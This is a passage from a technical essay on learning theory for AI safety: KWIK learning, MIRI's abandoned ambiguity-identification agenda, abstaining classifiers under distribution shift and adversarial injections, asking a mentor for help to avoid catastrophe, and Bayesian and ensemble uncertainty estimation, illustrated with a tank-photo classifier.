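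If V becomes empty, the algorithm concludes that the correct rule was not in H, but this never happens when there are only two possible labels. The learner sees a label only after its rules have disagreed, so at least one rule in V predicted "Soviet" and at least one predicted "US", and whichever label arrives, at least one rule remains. A person who also labeled some of the pictures that the learner had answered would soon find the error, but the KWIK protocol provides no labels for those.

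### Noisy labels and linear rules

A single wrong label can have the same effect as a missing rule. If an analyst mislabels the cloudy Soviet tank as "US", the learner permanently deletes the type rule. In the noisy version of KWIK, the learner therefore predicts a probability, such as how likely a person is to label a picture "Soviet", and relies on many observations instead of one.

The simplest case is a biased coin with an unknown probability of heads. The learner returns ⊥ and watches the coin land until the observed frequency is reliable enough, which takes

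B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

observations. To be within 0.05 of the true probability with 99% confidence, it needs 1,060. The same label without noise would take one question. And this is the cost for one coin, in other words for one kind of input whose probability tells the learner nothing about any other kind.

To choose among several rules when observations are noisy, the learner compares the rules' predictions and abstains when they differ by too much. One observation isn't enough to eliminate a rule, so the learner adds up each rule's squared errors over all the inputs on which the rules disagreed, and drops a rule once its total is convincingly higher than another's. For k rules with fixed predictions, the number of abstentions grows roughly as (k/ε²) ln(k/δ).

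KWIK learning can also handle some infinite classes. Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly travels through a network and tries to find the route with the lowest total cost. Each road has a known list of three numbers x, and its cost is w·x, where w is a list of three weights, [1, 2, 0], that the agent doesn't know. After one trip along the middle route, at a total cost of 13, the agent knows that a road with x = [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with x = [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary regression might estimate w as [1, 1, 1], which fits both observations exactly. Those weights give the top route a cost of 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle route and never discovers that the top one costs only 12.

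A KWIK learner works out which costs already follow from the observations. A road with x = [0, 1, 1] must cost 2 for every w that fits the observations, because [0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0]. But [0, 0, 1] is not a combination of the two observed lists, so its cost could be anything, and the learner returns ⊥. Every abstention adds a list that is independent of the earlier ones. At most d lists of d numbers can be independent, so the learner abstains at most d times.

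With noise, the bound for linear rules rises from d to Õ(d³/ε⁴), where the Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 features and an accuracy of 0.1, d³/ε⁴ is ten billion. A real run might need far fewer questions than this upper bound, but a guarantee this large would be useless to the person answering them.

### Classes that need too many questions

Some classes are easy to learn if a few mistakes are allowed but impractical to learn if none are. Li and colleagues give the example of conjunctions, which are rules such as "Soviet if features 2, 5 and 9 are all present". With n yes-or-no features, a mistake-bound learner can answer "no" whenever it is uncertain and make at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need a number of abstentions that grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2). For 40 features, the mistake-bound learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may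 need on the order of a million abstentions.

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives an example that makes the reason easier to see. Exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs is positive. A learner that answers "no" until it is corrected makes one mistake, on the positive input, and then knows the label of every input. A KWIK learner can't risk that mistake. Until it has found the positive input, any input it hasn't seen might be the one, so in the worst case it abstains 2ⁿ − 1 times.

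Similarly, if one input in a million is catastrophic and nothing in H connects it to the others, a learner that must never be wrong has to ask about nearly every input. The |H| − 1 bound does not help with large classes either. Even a network with only 100 on-off settings can represent up to 2¹⁰⁰ rules, or about 10³⁰. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for classes such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear rules.

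### Relaxing the assumptions

Sayedi and colleagues allow the learner a few mistakes. For example, with a class of a million rules and a budget of one mistake, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules predict each label for an input. If the minority has at least 1,000 rules, the learner abstains, and the true label then eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. If the minority is smaller, the learner gives the majority's answer. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and the learner can eliminate the wrong ones with fewer than 1,000 further abstentions.

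That makes fewer than 2,000 questions, compared with 999,999 if no mistakes are allowed. Adjusting the threshold along the way reduces the bound to √(2|H|), or about 1,414. The general bound for k mistakes is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)), which gives 300 questions for two mistakes. With 20 mistakes allowed, the learner can follow the majority and never ask. The problem is equivalent to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, when only a few eggs may break.

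Allowing one mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions, but this is hard to use where MIRI wanted the guarantee. An adversary chooses the inputs, so the mistake may come on the input where it does the most damage. The correct rule still has to be in H, and the learner now needs to see the label after every round, including rounds in which it answered. The general algorithm is also slow because it counts votes over the whole class, although Sayedi and colleagues found fast versions for two classes.

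Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, keep the demand for no mistakes but drop the limit on abstentions. Their system translates questions into database queries, and it answers only if every translation scheme that fits the training examples gives the same result. In the basic model, each word contributes a fixed collection of symbols to the query. Given the translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", the system can translate "area of Ohio" by subtracting the first from the second and adding the third. If the true scheme is in the class of schemes considered, every answer is correct, and no method that is always correct can answer more questions using the same class and examples.

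Infinitely many schemes may fit once the method allows fractional values, but the system only has to compare two. It finds one scheme that fits and draws the other at random from a small region of fitting schemes around it. If any two fitting schemes disagree about an input, these two will disagree about it with probability 1. Agreement between them is therefore conclusive, whereas agreement between two retrained neural networks was only weak evidence that no rival rule exists. This is because each output here is a linear function of the scheme's parameters, so the two schemes could agree by accident only if the random draw landed on an infinitely thin slice of the region.

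Khani and colleagues also tested the approach on GeoQuery, a standard set of questions about geography. The system recovered 59% of the complete queries and abstained on the rest, and every answer it gave was correct. This is encouraging, but it is one result on one dataset, and the proof does not cover it because GeoQuery does not satisfy the model's assumptions. Their method can also tolerate errors in the training labels if somebody specifies the maximum number in advance. A higher maximum lets more schemes fit the labels, so the schemes are unanimous less often.

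Neither approach removes realizability from the proof, which Li and colleagues had listed as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, addressed it with an agnostic version of KWIK that allows for some error in even the best available rule. They show that an efficient learner in this sense still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, one of the main uses of the original framework. But they find that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions even for linear rules, which they considered a severe limitation.

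Allowing small errors would also do little for the tank classifier without its type rule. Each of the three remaining rules is completely wrong about at least one of the four kinds of picture, so none of them is "close to correct" if that means nearly right on every input.

### The grain of truth

Taylor tried a different way to weaken realizability. In her 2016 talk, published by MIRI, she objected that the actual universe will not be in a system's hypothesis class, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the system. Her alternative gives the system a prior Q, which assigns every possible rule f a probability before any data arrive. Q is wrong in some way, and a better prior P exists but is unknown. The aim is for the system to do almost as well, on average over rules drawn from P, as one that knew P from the start.

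This is impossible if the two priors have nothing in common, so Taylor added the assumption that Q contains a "grain of truth":

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f.

The larger k is, the smaller the grain. The inequality means that Q is a mixture that gives P weight 1/k and something else the rest. Let E be any set of rules under which the system would make a serious mistake. Summing the inequality over E gives P(E) ≤ k·Q(E). So if the system can make a serious mistake improbable enough under its own prior, Q, the mistake is also improbable under the better prior, P.

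In the tank example, suppose Q gives each of the four rules a probability of 25%, and P gives the type rule 100%. Then k = 4. To keep the probability of a serious mistake under P at 1%, the system has to keep it at 0.25% under Q. It can't risk being wrong under any of the four rules, so it asks whenever they disagree, as a KWIK learner would. A larger k requires more caution. If k is a million, the system has to guard against possibilities to which it gives a probability of less than one in a million, and it may end up asking about almost everything.

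The assumption is weaker than realizability in one respect, since P may spread its probability over many rules, and the system never has to learn which part of its prior was good. It still fails if Q gives the type rule a probability of zero, because no finite k then satisfies the inequality. Taylor and colleagues had proposed applying the idea to a joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions, so that ambiguity need not mean disagreement between specific rules. They added that exact reasoning with such a distribution would be intractable, so the approach would need good approximations.

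Taylor said in the talk that the work was unfinished, but that initial results suggested a system could do fairly well and avoid catastrophes in at least some settings, such as online supervised learning. She pointed to posts that she and Ryan Carey had written on MIRI's research forum. *Online Learning 2*, which writes up one of Taylor's ideas, applies the grain of truth to rare catastrophes. A system has to choose one of several "arms", which are policies for responding to inputs. During an exploration phase it can try them safely, either in a simulation or by having people evaluate the proposed actions without carrying them out. It then commits to one arm for real use.

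If an arm causes a catastrophe on one input in a million, testing it on ordinary inputs will take about a million trials to reveal the problem. The post therefore assumes that the system can guess which inputs are dangerous. This guess is a probability distribution that gives each input at least 1/a of its probability among catastrophic cases. On average, at least one in every a inputs drawn from the guess will then be catastrophic for that arm. With a = 100, about a hundred trials will usually reveal the danger. The number of trials needed to choose a safe arm thus depends on the quality of the guess rather than the rarity of catastrophes.

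The post describes the requirements as seeming "very tricky to meet". The guess has to contain a grain of truth for every arm, at least one arm has to be free of catastrophic risk, and the system has to know the distribution of inputs it will face in use. That last requirement removes KWIK's main advantage, although relaxing it was planned as future work. The exploration phase would also be unsafe if the system could escape from its simulation. Because the system no longer asks about individual inputs once it is in use, even a complete success would have been more a method for testing policies than for identifying ambiguities.

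### Why the work stopped at MIRI

The agenda did not last long. In August 2016, starting work on it was one of MIRI's priorities. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) classified most of the agenda's research under "error tolerance" or "value specification", and scored progress in each category from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI had predicted a 3 in both for 2016 but gave itself a 1 for error tolerance and a 2 for value specification. It predicted a 1 in both for 2017. It also planned to spend the year on new, exploratory directions and keep that work private until at least late 2017.

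Taylor, who had officially led the project, explained her own reasons in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), where AAMLS abbreviates the title of the 2016 paper. She wrote that she had developed some concrete ideas about inductive ambiguity identification with Carey's help, but that in retrospect this line of thinking "seems like a dead end", though she was not highly confident of that. She had gained a slightly better but still vague understanding of the agenda's other problems, and had made no concrete progress towards solving them.

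Her main explanation was that the problems were very hard. She and her colleagues had mostly chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. They usually argued that a problem was solvable because an existing method had a flaw and people somehow manage to do better. By contrast, MIRI's older research on topics such as reasoning about unproven mathematical statements had begun with a strong intuition that a solution existed, and it had made more progress.

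Taylor also preferred theory to experiments, and the problems turned out to be poorly suited to pure theory because there was no clear mathematical standard for recognizing a solution. Her example was the problem of giving a system goals about the world itself instead of about its sensor readings, which was also on the list. She was not sure that this problem had any recognizable mathematical statement. KWIK learning does have a clear standard, since an algorithm either satisfies the two conditions or it doesn't. But when the correct rule may be missing from H, it is unclear what the learner should notice or how anyone would prove that it will.

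She had come to think that some central problems in AI safety are philosophically as well as mathematically hard, and that formalizing current ideas about them would fail because the ideas are confused. She still recommended the 2016 paper to newcomers as a list of problems to think about.

Taylor's account is weak evidence that the problem has no solution, because MIRI put little work into it. She wrote that the official story was somewhat misleading because she had mostly done other things while in charge of the agenda, including work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. The dead end she described was one approach that a few people had pursued for less than a year. Since 2018, other researchers have proved new guarantees for learners that can abstain or ask for help.

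## Later guarantees for learners that may ask for help

KWIK learning requires every answer to be accurate even when an adversary picks the inputs, so for many classes of rules the learner must ask an impractical number of questions. Later researchers usually kept the adversary but made the problem easier in other ways. Some allowed a small share of errors or showed the learner the test inputs in advance, and others mixed the adversary's inputs with ordinary ones.

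Taylor and colleagues rejected conformal prediction because a 95% guarantee still allows significant mistakes. The method also offers no protection against an adversary, because it assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose exactly one of 1,001 exchangeable photographs shows a cloudy Soviet tank. The chance that this photograph comes last, after the learner has seen the other thousand, is 1 in 1,001. But an adversary who sees the training set before choosing the next photograph can make the unfamiliar one come last every time.

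### Test inputs from anywhere

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, assume no connection between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. Their learner gets n labeled examples from a distribution P and n unlabeled test inputs from a second distribution Q, which may be anything. It returns a rule h and a set S of inputs on which h will answer, and it abstains outside S. If h\* is the correct rule, two numbers measure the result:

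- the rejection rate on P, which is the probability that an input from P falls outside S;
- the error rate on Q, which is the probability that an input x from Q falls inside S and h(x) ≠ h\*(x).

Rejections from Q have no fixed limit, because the learner may have good reason to reject every input. For example, if every test picture shows a US tank in sunshine, the original tank photographs do not support any answer. When Q is close to P, rejections from Q are rare too. Their rate exceeds the rejection rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs.

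The learner has to see the test inputs before it chooses S. Otherwise an adversary could find one input that h gets wrong and submit it repeatedly. Each copy might look ordinary by itself, but a thousand copies in one place are suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with rules that label a number positive if it lies in some interval. If all the training examples are negative, the positive interval must lie in a gap between two neighboring training examples, or beyond all of them on one side. The learner rejects all the test inputs in any such gap that contains more than k of them and labels the rest negative, so it makes at most k errors.

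Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends the idea to other classes of rules. S contains every possible input at the start.

1. Find a rule h that fits the training labels.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs in S.
3. If the two rules disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, remove from S every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

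The correct rule h\* fits the training labels, so step 2 always considers it. If the accepted test inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a fraction ε of all test inputs, h\* would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

For the tank classifier, suppose h is the weather rule, ε is 5%, and the 1,000 test pictures include 300 cloudy Soviet tanks and 10 sunny US ones. The type rule fits the same training labels but disagrees with h on all 310, so Rejectron rejects both kinds of picture. This improves on comparing retrained copies of a network, which may all have learned the weather rule, because Rejectron searches the whole class for the strongest rival to h. But if the only such pictures in the test set are 10 cloudy Soviet tanks, the greatest possible disagreement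 is 1%, which is below ε, so Rejectron stops without rejecting anything and the weather rule mislabels all ten.

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a rule for every possible combination of labels on them, and d is the size of the largest set it shatters. The four tank rules have d = 2, because they give all four combinations of labels to the two unseen kinds of picture. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's rejection rate on P is at most ε\* and its error rate on Q is at most 2ε\*, where

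ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For d = 10, a million training examples, a million test inputs and 99% confidence, the bounds are 3.4% for rejections and 6.8% for errors. If Q were the same as P, the error would shrink roughly as d/n, much faster than √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues proved that when P and Q differ, no learner can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor for some classes.

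A learner can also reduce its errors by rejecting more inputs. Up to constants and logarithms, an error rate of ε comes with a rejection rate of d/(nε). With d = 10, an error rate of one in a million and a rejection rate of 1% would take about a billion labeled examples, and the learner could still make a serious mistake. Similar bounds hold even if an adversary who knows the training examples, h and the algorithm replaces any of the test inputs, a much stronger attack than conformal prediction can withstand.

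These guarantees assume that h\* is in the class and stays the same between training and use. If the best available rule errs on a share η of both the training and the test inputs, the combined rate of errors and rejections can't in general fall below a constant multiple of √η. For an η of 1%, that limit is on the order of 10%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also tried a simplified version on handwritten letters, training only on lower-case ones. In one test they repeated letters that the classifier got wrong many times over, and in another they mixed in capitals. The method reached high accuracy and mostly rejected the repeated errors or the capitals. This version looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, so it can be used with any separately trained classifier, though it may reject some inputs unnecessarily.

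### Rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule in the class. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that this problem is NP-hard even for very simple classes, so there is probably no fast general method. Klivans had earlier helped to develop a less demanding alternative, testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. A TDS learner receives the same kinds of data but accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. It must accept if the training and test distributions are identical, and whenever it accepts, its rule must have an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution.

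Klivans and colleagues proved that deciding whether to reject all the test inputs and choosing which ones to reject are equivalent tasks if one assumes nothing about the training distribution. They convert a TDS learner into one that rejects individual inputs. Whenever the TDS learner rejects, it has distinguished the training and test distributions using some number m of samples. From this they build a classifier that predicts which distribution a single input came from slightly better than chance, with an advantage of about 1/m. Repeating the process divides the inputs into regions. In some regions, the TDS learner accepts and supplies a rule. Others contain almost only test inputs, and the new learner rejects those. The remaining regions contain so few test inputs that errors there add little to the total error.

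The equivalence makes fast algorithms unlikely, because an efficient TDS learner for linear rules would also efficiently learn DNFs, which are rules such as "Soviet if features 2 and 5 are present, or features 3, 7 and 9 are present". Computer scientists have tried for decades to learn DNFs efficiently and widely believe the problem is intractable.

One way around the obstacle is to let the learner choose inputs and obtain their labels before it sees the test set. Suppose the correct linear rule returns the sign of w·x, where w and every input x have length one, and the learner has used the labels to find an estimate ŵ within γ/3 of w. Then ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3 for every x. If ŵ·x is at least 2γ/3 away from zero, its sign must be correct, wherever x came from. The learner answers on those inputs and transforms the rest so that more of them lie far from the boundary. Klivans and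 colleagues showed that this method is efficient for any training distribution, provided somebody can correctly label the inputs the learner picks.

Another approach assumes that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution but allows any test distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that first fits a rule to the training data. It then looks for a polynomial whose average, counted only over inputs the rule labels positive, is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs. The algorithm rejects the inputs where the polynomial is large, does the same for inputs labeled negative, and repeats. Each step removes a disproportionately larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs. For DNFs of size s over d independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to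 be yes or no, the running time falls from about d^√s to d^(log² s), ignoring constants and smaller factors. Real photographs do not follow such a distribution, so we can learn little about image classifiers from this result.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) reports the first provably efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. One runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, under conditions on the training distribution. The networks MIRI had in mind are far deeper.

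TDS researchers have also studied what happens when no rule in the class is exactly right. Let λ be the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single rule in the class achieves. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) proposes that the learned rule h should disagree with each rule f in the class on at most a fraction err(f) + ε of the test inputs, where err(f) is f's training error. So h must nearly agree on the test data with every rule that fits the training data well, much as Rejectron requires. Applying this condition to the rule that achieves λ shows that h's test error is at most λ + ε. Earlier TDS guarantees had an additional term for the lowest training error in the class.

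But λ depends on test labels, which the learner does not have. Suppose one tank in ten in the test pictures is a captured Soviet tank in American hands, all of these appear in sunshine, and the pictures otherwise look as they did in training. All four tank rules misclassify these tanks, so λ is 10%. The training and test pictures have the same distribution, so a TDS learner has to accept, and the user gets no warning about the errors.

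### One input at a time

A classifier in use often has to respond before it has seen a whole batch of inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of T inputs drawn independently from one "clean" distribution, except that before each round an adversary can choose to insert an input of its own. The learner answers or abstains without knowing whether the input was inserted, and then sees the correct label. Its total error is the number of wrong answers on all inputs plus the number of abstentions on clean ones. Because abstentions on inserted inputs don't count, the adversary can be allowed to insert any number of them.

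A rule with one brightness threshold shows why this helps. A picture is "Soviet" if its brightness is at least a, a value the learner doesn't know. After a few labels, a must lie in the gap between the brightest picture labeled "US" and the dimmest one labeled "Soviet". If an adversary supplied every input and the learner always had to answer, the adversary could keep choosing pictures in that gap and force an unlimited number of mistakes.

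Suppose the learner may abstain and knows the clean distribution, and let g be the probability that a clean input falls in the gap. A new point in the gap splits it in two, and the label determines which part remains. The learner gives the answer that, if correct, would leave the more probable part, so each mistake at least halves g. Once g is below 1/T, the learner abstains on everything in the gap, which on average means abstaining on at most one clean input over T rounds. Twenty halvings bring g below one in a million, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes in a million rounds.

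Goel and colleagues extended this method to every class with a finite VC dimension d by tracking the probability that the remaining rules shatter k random clean inputs. Their total error grows as d² log T. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved this to d log T by summing the probabilities for all k, each weighted by β^k. The sum starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, never falls below 1 while a rule remains, and shrinks by at least a quarter with every mistake. The learner therefore makes at most d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3) mistakes, and it abstains on at most 2T/β clean inputs on average. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, setting β = T gives at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two abstentions on clean inputs.

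The bounds are much worse if the learner doesn't know the clean distribution. Blanchard and colleagues give an algorithm that makes roughly T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions, for an α the user chooses, provided the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. With d = 10 and a million rounds, and leaving out constants, the user could choose 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 clean abstentions, or 32 mistakes and about 316,000 clean abstentions. They also proved that some classes allow no better tradeoff. So in this setting, it is impossible to guarantee for every class of a given VC dimension what MIRI wanted, a learner that asks rarely and soon stops making mistakes.

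The proof needs only exchangeability, the assumption behind conformal prediction, and needs it only for the clean inputs in the stream. The known guarantees are weaker if the adversary can react to the learner. For linear rules with p features, they include an extra term of order p⁵, and p⁵ is ten billion for 100 features.

The learner can do almost as well without seeing the label after it abstains, but it needs the label after every answer. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch, starts working ahead, and then finds out whether the prediction was correct. A tank classifier does not automatically get such feedback.

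The 2025 thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* corrects parts of Goel and colleagues' argument for unknown distributions. As a first step toward handling wrong labels, it also gives a learner for thresholds that tolerates random label noise if it is given the distribution.

### Actions that cannot be undone

These bounds treat all mistakes as equally bad. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent whose actions may cause irreparable harm. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every round. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of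 getting through all of them.

The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. The mentor follows a fixed policy and may be imperfect, so an agent with no regret is only as likely to avoid catastrophe as its mentor.

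They first show that this is impossible without further restrictions. For example, suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the agent can't use the right action in one section to predict the right action in another. Each wrong action adds a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks for help in only 1,000 of the sections has to guess in the others and acts wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been safe.

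Their positive result makes two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A class with finite VC dimension suffices if the adversary cannot concentrate the inputs on a very small set, and a stricter limit on the class's complexity allows fully adversarial inputs. The second assumption, "local generalization", is that copying the mentor's action from a similar input is nearly as safe as taking the mentor's action for the current one. The extra risk is at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some constant L.

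The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor for help at random times, and uses the answers to update the weights. In other rounds, it picks a policy according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action. The algorithm takes the action if the current input is close enough to an earlier one for which the mentor chose the same action, and otherwise asks for help. Learning from the random questions keeps wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be.

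For inputs described by n numbers, regret over T rounds shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds with n = 1 give a regret of about 1% and 100,000 questions. With n = 10, they give a regret of about 52% and 720,000 questions, and halving the share of rounds with a question would take 2⁴², or more than four trillion, times as many rounds. That share eventually falls toward zero, but for an input as complex as a photograph, the proof gives no useful guarantee on a practical timescale. Running the algorithm is also impractical, because the number of policies it has to weigh can grow exponentially with d.

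Local generalization is also questionable in some cases. Two street scenes may differ only in the few pixels that show whether a traffic light is red or green, yet the safe action in one is dangerous in the other. With pixels as inputs, L would have to be enormous. Plaut and colleagues reply that the assumption only has to hold for some numerical description of the situation, but the agent has to measure distances in that description. They also show that some such assumption is unavoidable, because without one any deviation from the mentor could be fatal. The agent would then have to make no mistakes, which is impossible even for classes with a finite VC dimension and inputs that are not concentrated.

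Work by Cohen and Hutter and by Kosoy combines asking for help with Bayesian inference. Such an agent starts with a probability for each possible model of the world and updates these probabilities as it learns. Its starting distribution must include the true model or something close to it, which is the realizability assumption applied to the whole environment. The world must also be simple enough for the calculations to be feasible.

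In 2024, Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world that its own actions permanently change. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for such worlds, even those with infinitely many possible states. Its regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The algorithm still relies on a mentor and on similarities between states.

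AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the related unsolved problem of letting an agent pass on unsafe or uncertain items while its overseer still learns as much as possible and total regret stays bounded. According to the agenda, continued training during use limits only the average regret, so individual errors could still occur.

None of these guarantees fully removes the need for realizability. The weaker assumptions in the table still require either a rule that is nearly right or a mentor whose policy is in a known class.

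| Work | Inputs allowed in use | Errors | Abstentions or questions | Assumption about the correct rule | Works with neural networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any, but the learner sees the test set first | A small share | Few on inputs like the training data | In the class, or a rule in the class is nearly right in both training and use | Only with a perfect search for the best-fitting rule; the simplified version can accompany any classifier |
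| TDS learning, as in Klivans and colleagues | Any distribution | A small share if the learner accepts | The learner may reject the whole test set | In the class; newer versions add λ to the error | Efficient for some networks with one hidden layer |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Clean inputs mixed with any number of inserted ones | About d log T if the learner knows the clean distribution | About two on clean inputs in that case | In the class | No practical algorithm |
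| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Adversarial, with limits that depend on the class | Added risk of catastrophe approaches zero | Share of rounds with a question approaches zero | Mentor's policy in a known class, plus local generalization | No practical algorithm |

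## Estimating uncertainty with Bayesian networks and ensembles

Engineers estimating a large neural network's uncertainty usually do without the guarantees described so far. They collect a sample of rules that fit the training data, or a probability distribution over such rules, and treat disagreement among the rules as a warning. Unlike the provable algorithms, this works with networks of any size, but it only helps if the right rule is in the sample.

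Taylor and colleagues discussed the idea in 2016. A Bayesian classifier starts with a prior p(w) over the settings w of its adjustable numbers. The training data D then raise the probability of the settings that predict the labels well:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w).

This updated distribution is the posterior. To classify a new input, the classifier averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If settings that fit the data equally well give the input different labels, the average is near 50% and the classifier can ask a person.

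Taylor and colleagues imagined a tank classifier with a variable L for how much light levels matter to the label. The training photographs don't determine L, so the classifier's uncertainty would be especially high for any picture whose label depends on L. They wrote that the difficulty is having the right variables and tracking the probabilities efficiently.

### How the prior affects the answer

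A classifier with two weights shows why the choice of variables matters. Let t be +1 for a Soviet tank and −1 for a US one, and let b be +1 for a sunny picture and −1 for a cloudy one. The classifier returns "Soviet" if w₁t + w₂b is positive. Before training, the weights are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero.

In the training photographs, t always equals b, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ > 0 fits. For a cloudy Soviet tank, the score is w₁ − w₂, which by symmetry is positive for exactly half of the fitting pairs. The classifier therefore gives "Soviet" a probability of 50%, as MIRI would want.

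If the camera software instead records brightness as +10 or −10, the share of fitting pairs that label the cloudy Soviet tank "Soviet" becomes (2/π) arctan(1/10), or about 6%. With +100 and −100, the share is 0.6%. The photographs are as ambiguous as before, but the classifier is now confident that the tank is American because of a choice of units that nobody recognized as an assumption about tanks.

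### Separating disagreement from noise

An average of 50% can also mean that every rule is unsure, for instance because the photograph is blurred. Entropy makes it possible to tell the two cases apart. For a yes-or-no label with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which ranges from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for a probability of 50%. If M models give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, and their average is p̄, then

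H(p̄) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average on the right is the expected entropy, which estimates the noise in the labels, or aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It estimates epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove, and it is zero when all the models give the same probability.

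| Probability of "Soviet" from two models | Total uncertainty (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If one model has learned tank type and the other has learned the weather, a Soviet tank on a cloudy day produces the first row, and the high mutual information is a good reason to ask for a label. If both have learned the weather, they each give "Soviet" a probability of 0.01. The uncertainties then match the last row, so the system returns "US" with high confidence and doesn't ask for a label.

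### Dropout and deep ensembles

Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a large network, so engineers approximate it. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that dropout, already a common training method, can provide an approximation. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which helps to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally stop using it after training. To estimate uncertainty, they keep using it, run the same input through the network many times, and measure how much the outputs vary.

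Gal and Ghahramani proved that a network of any depth, with dropout before every layer of weights, is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to functions directly. Taylor and colleagues cited this as progress on the overconfidence of neural networks. The method takes little computation because it needs only one trained network, but relying on one network also makes it weaker at detecting ambiguity. If the network has learned to measure brightness, switching off some of its units is unlikely to make it recognize types of tank.

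In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods and tested them on ImageNet. The method trains several networks separately on the same task, from different random starting points, and averages their predicted probabilities. Separately trained networks can learn different rules, but simplicity bias can also lead them all to the same shortcut.

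### Results when the data change

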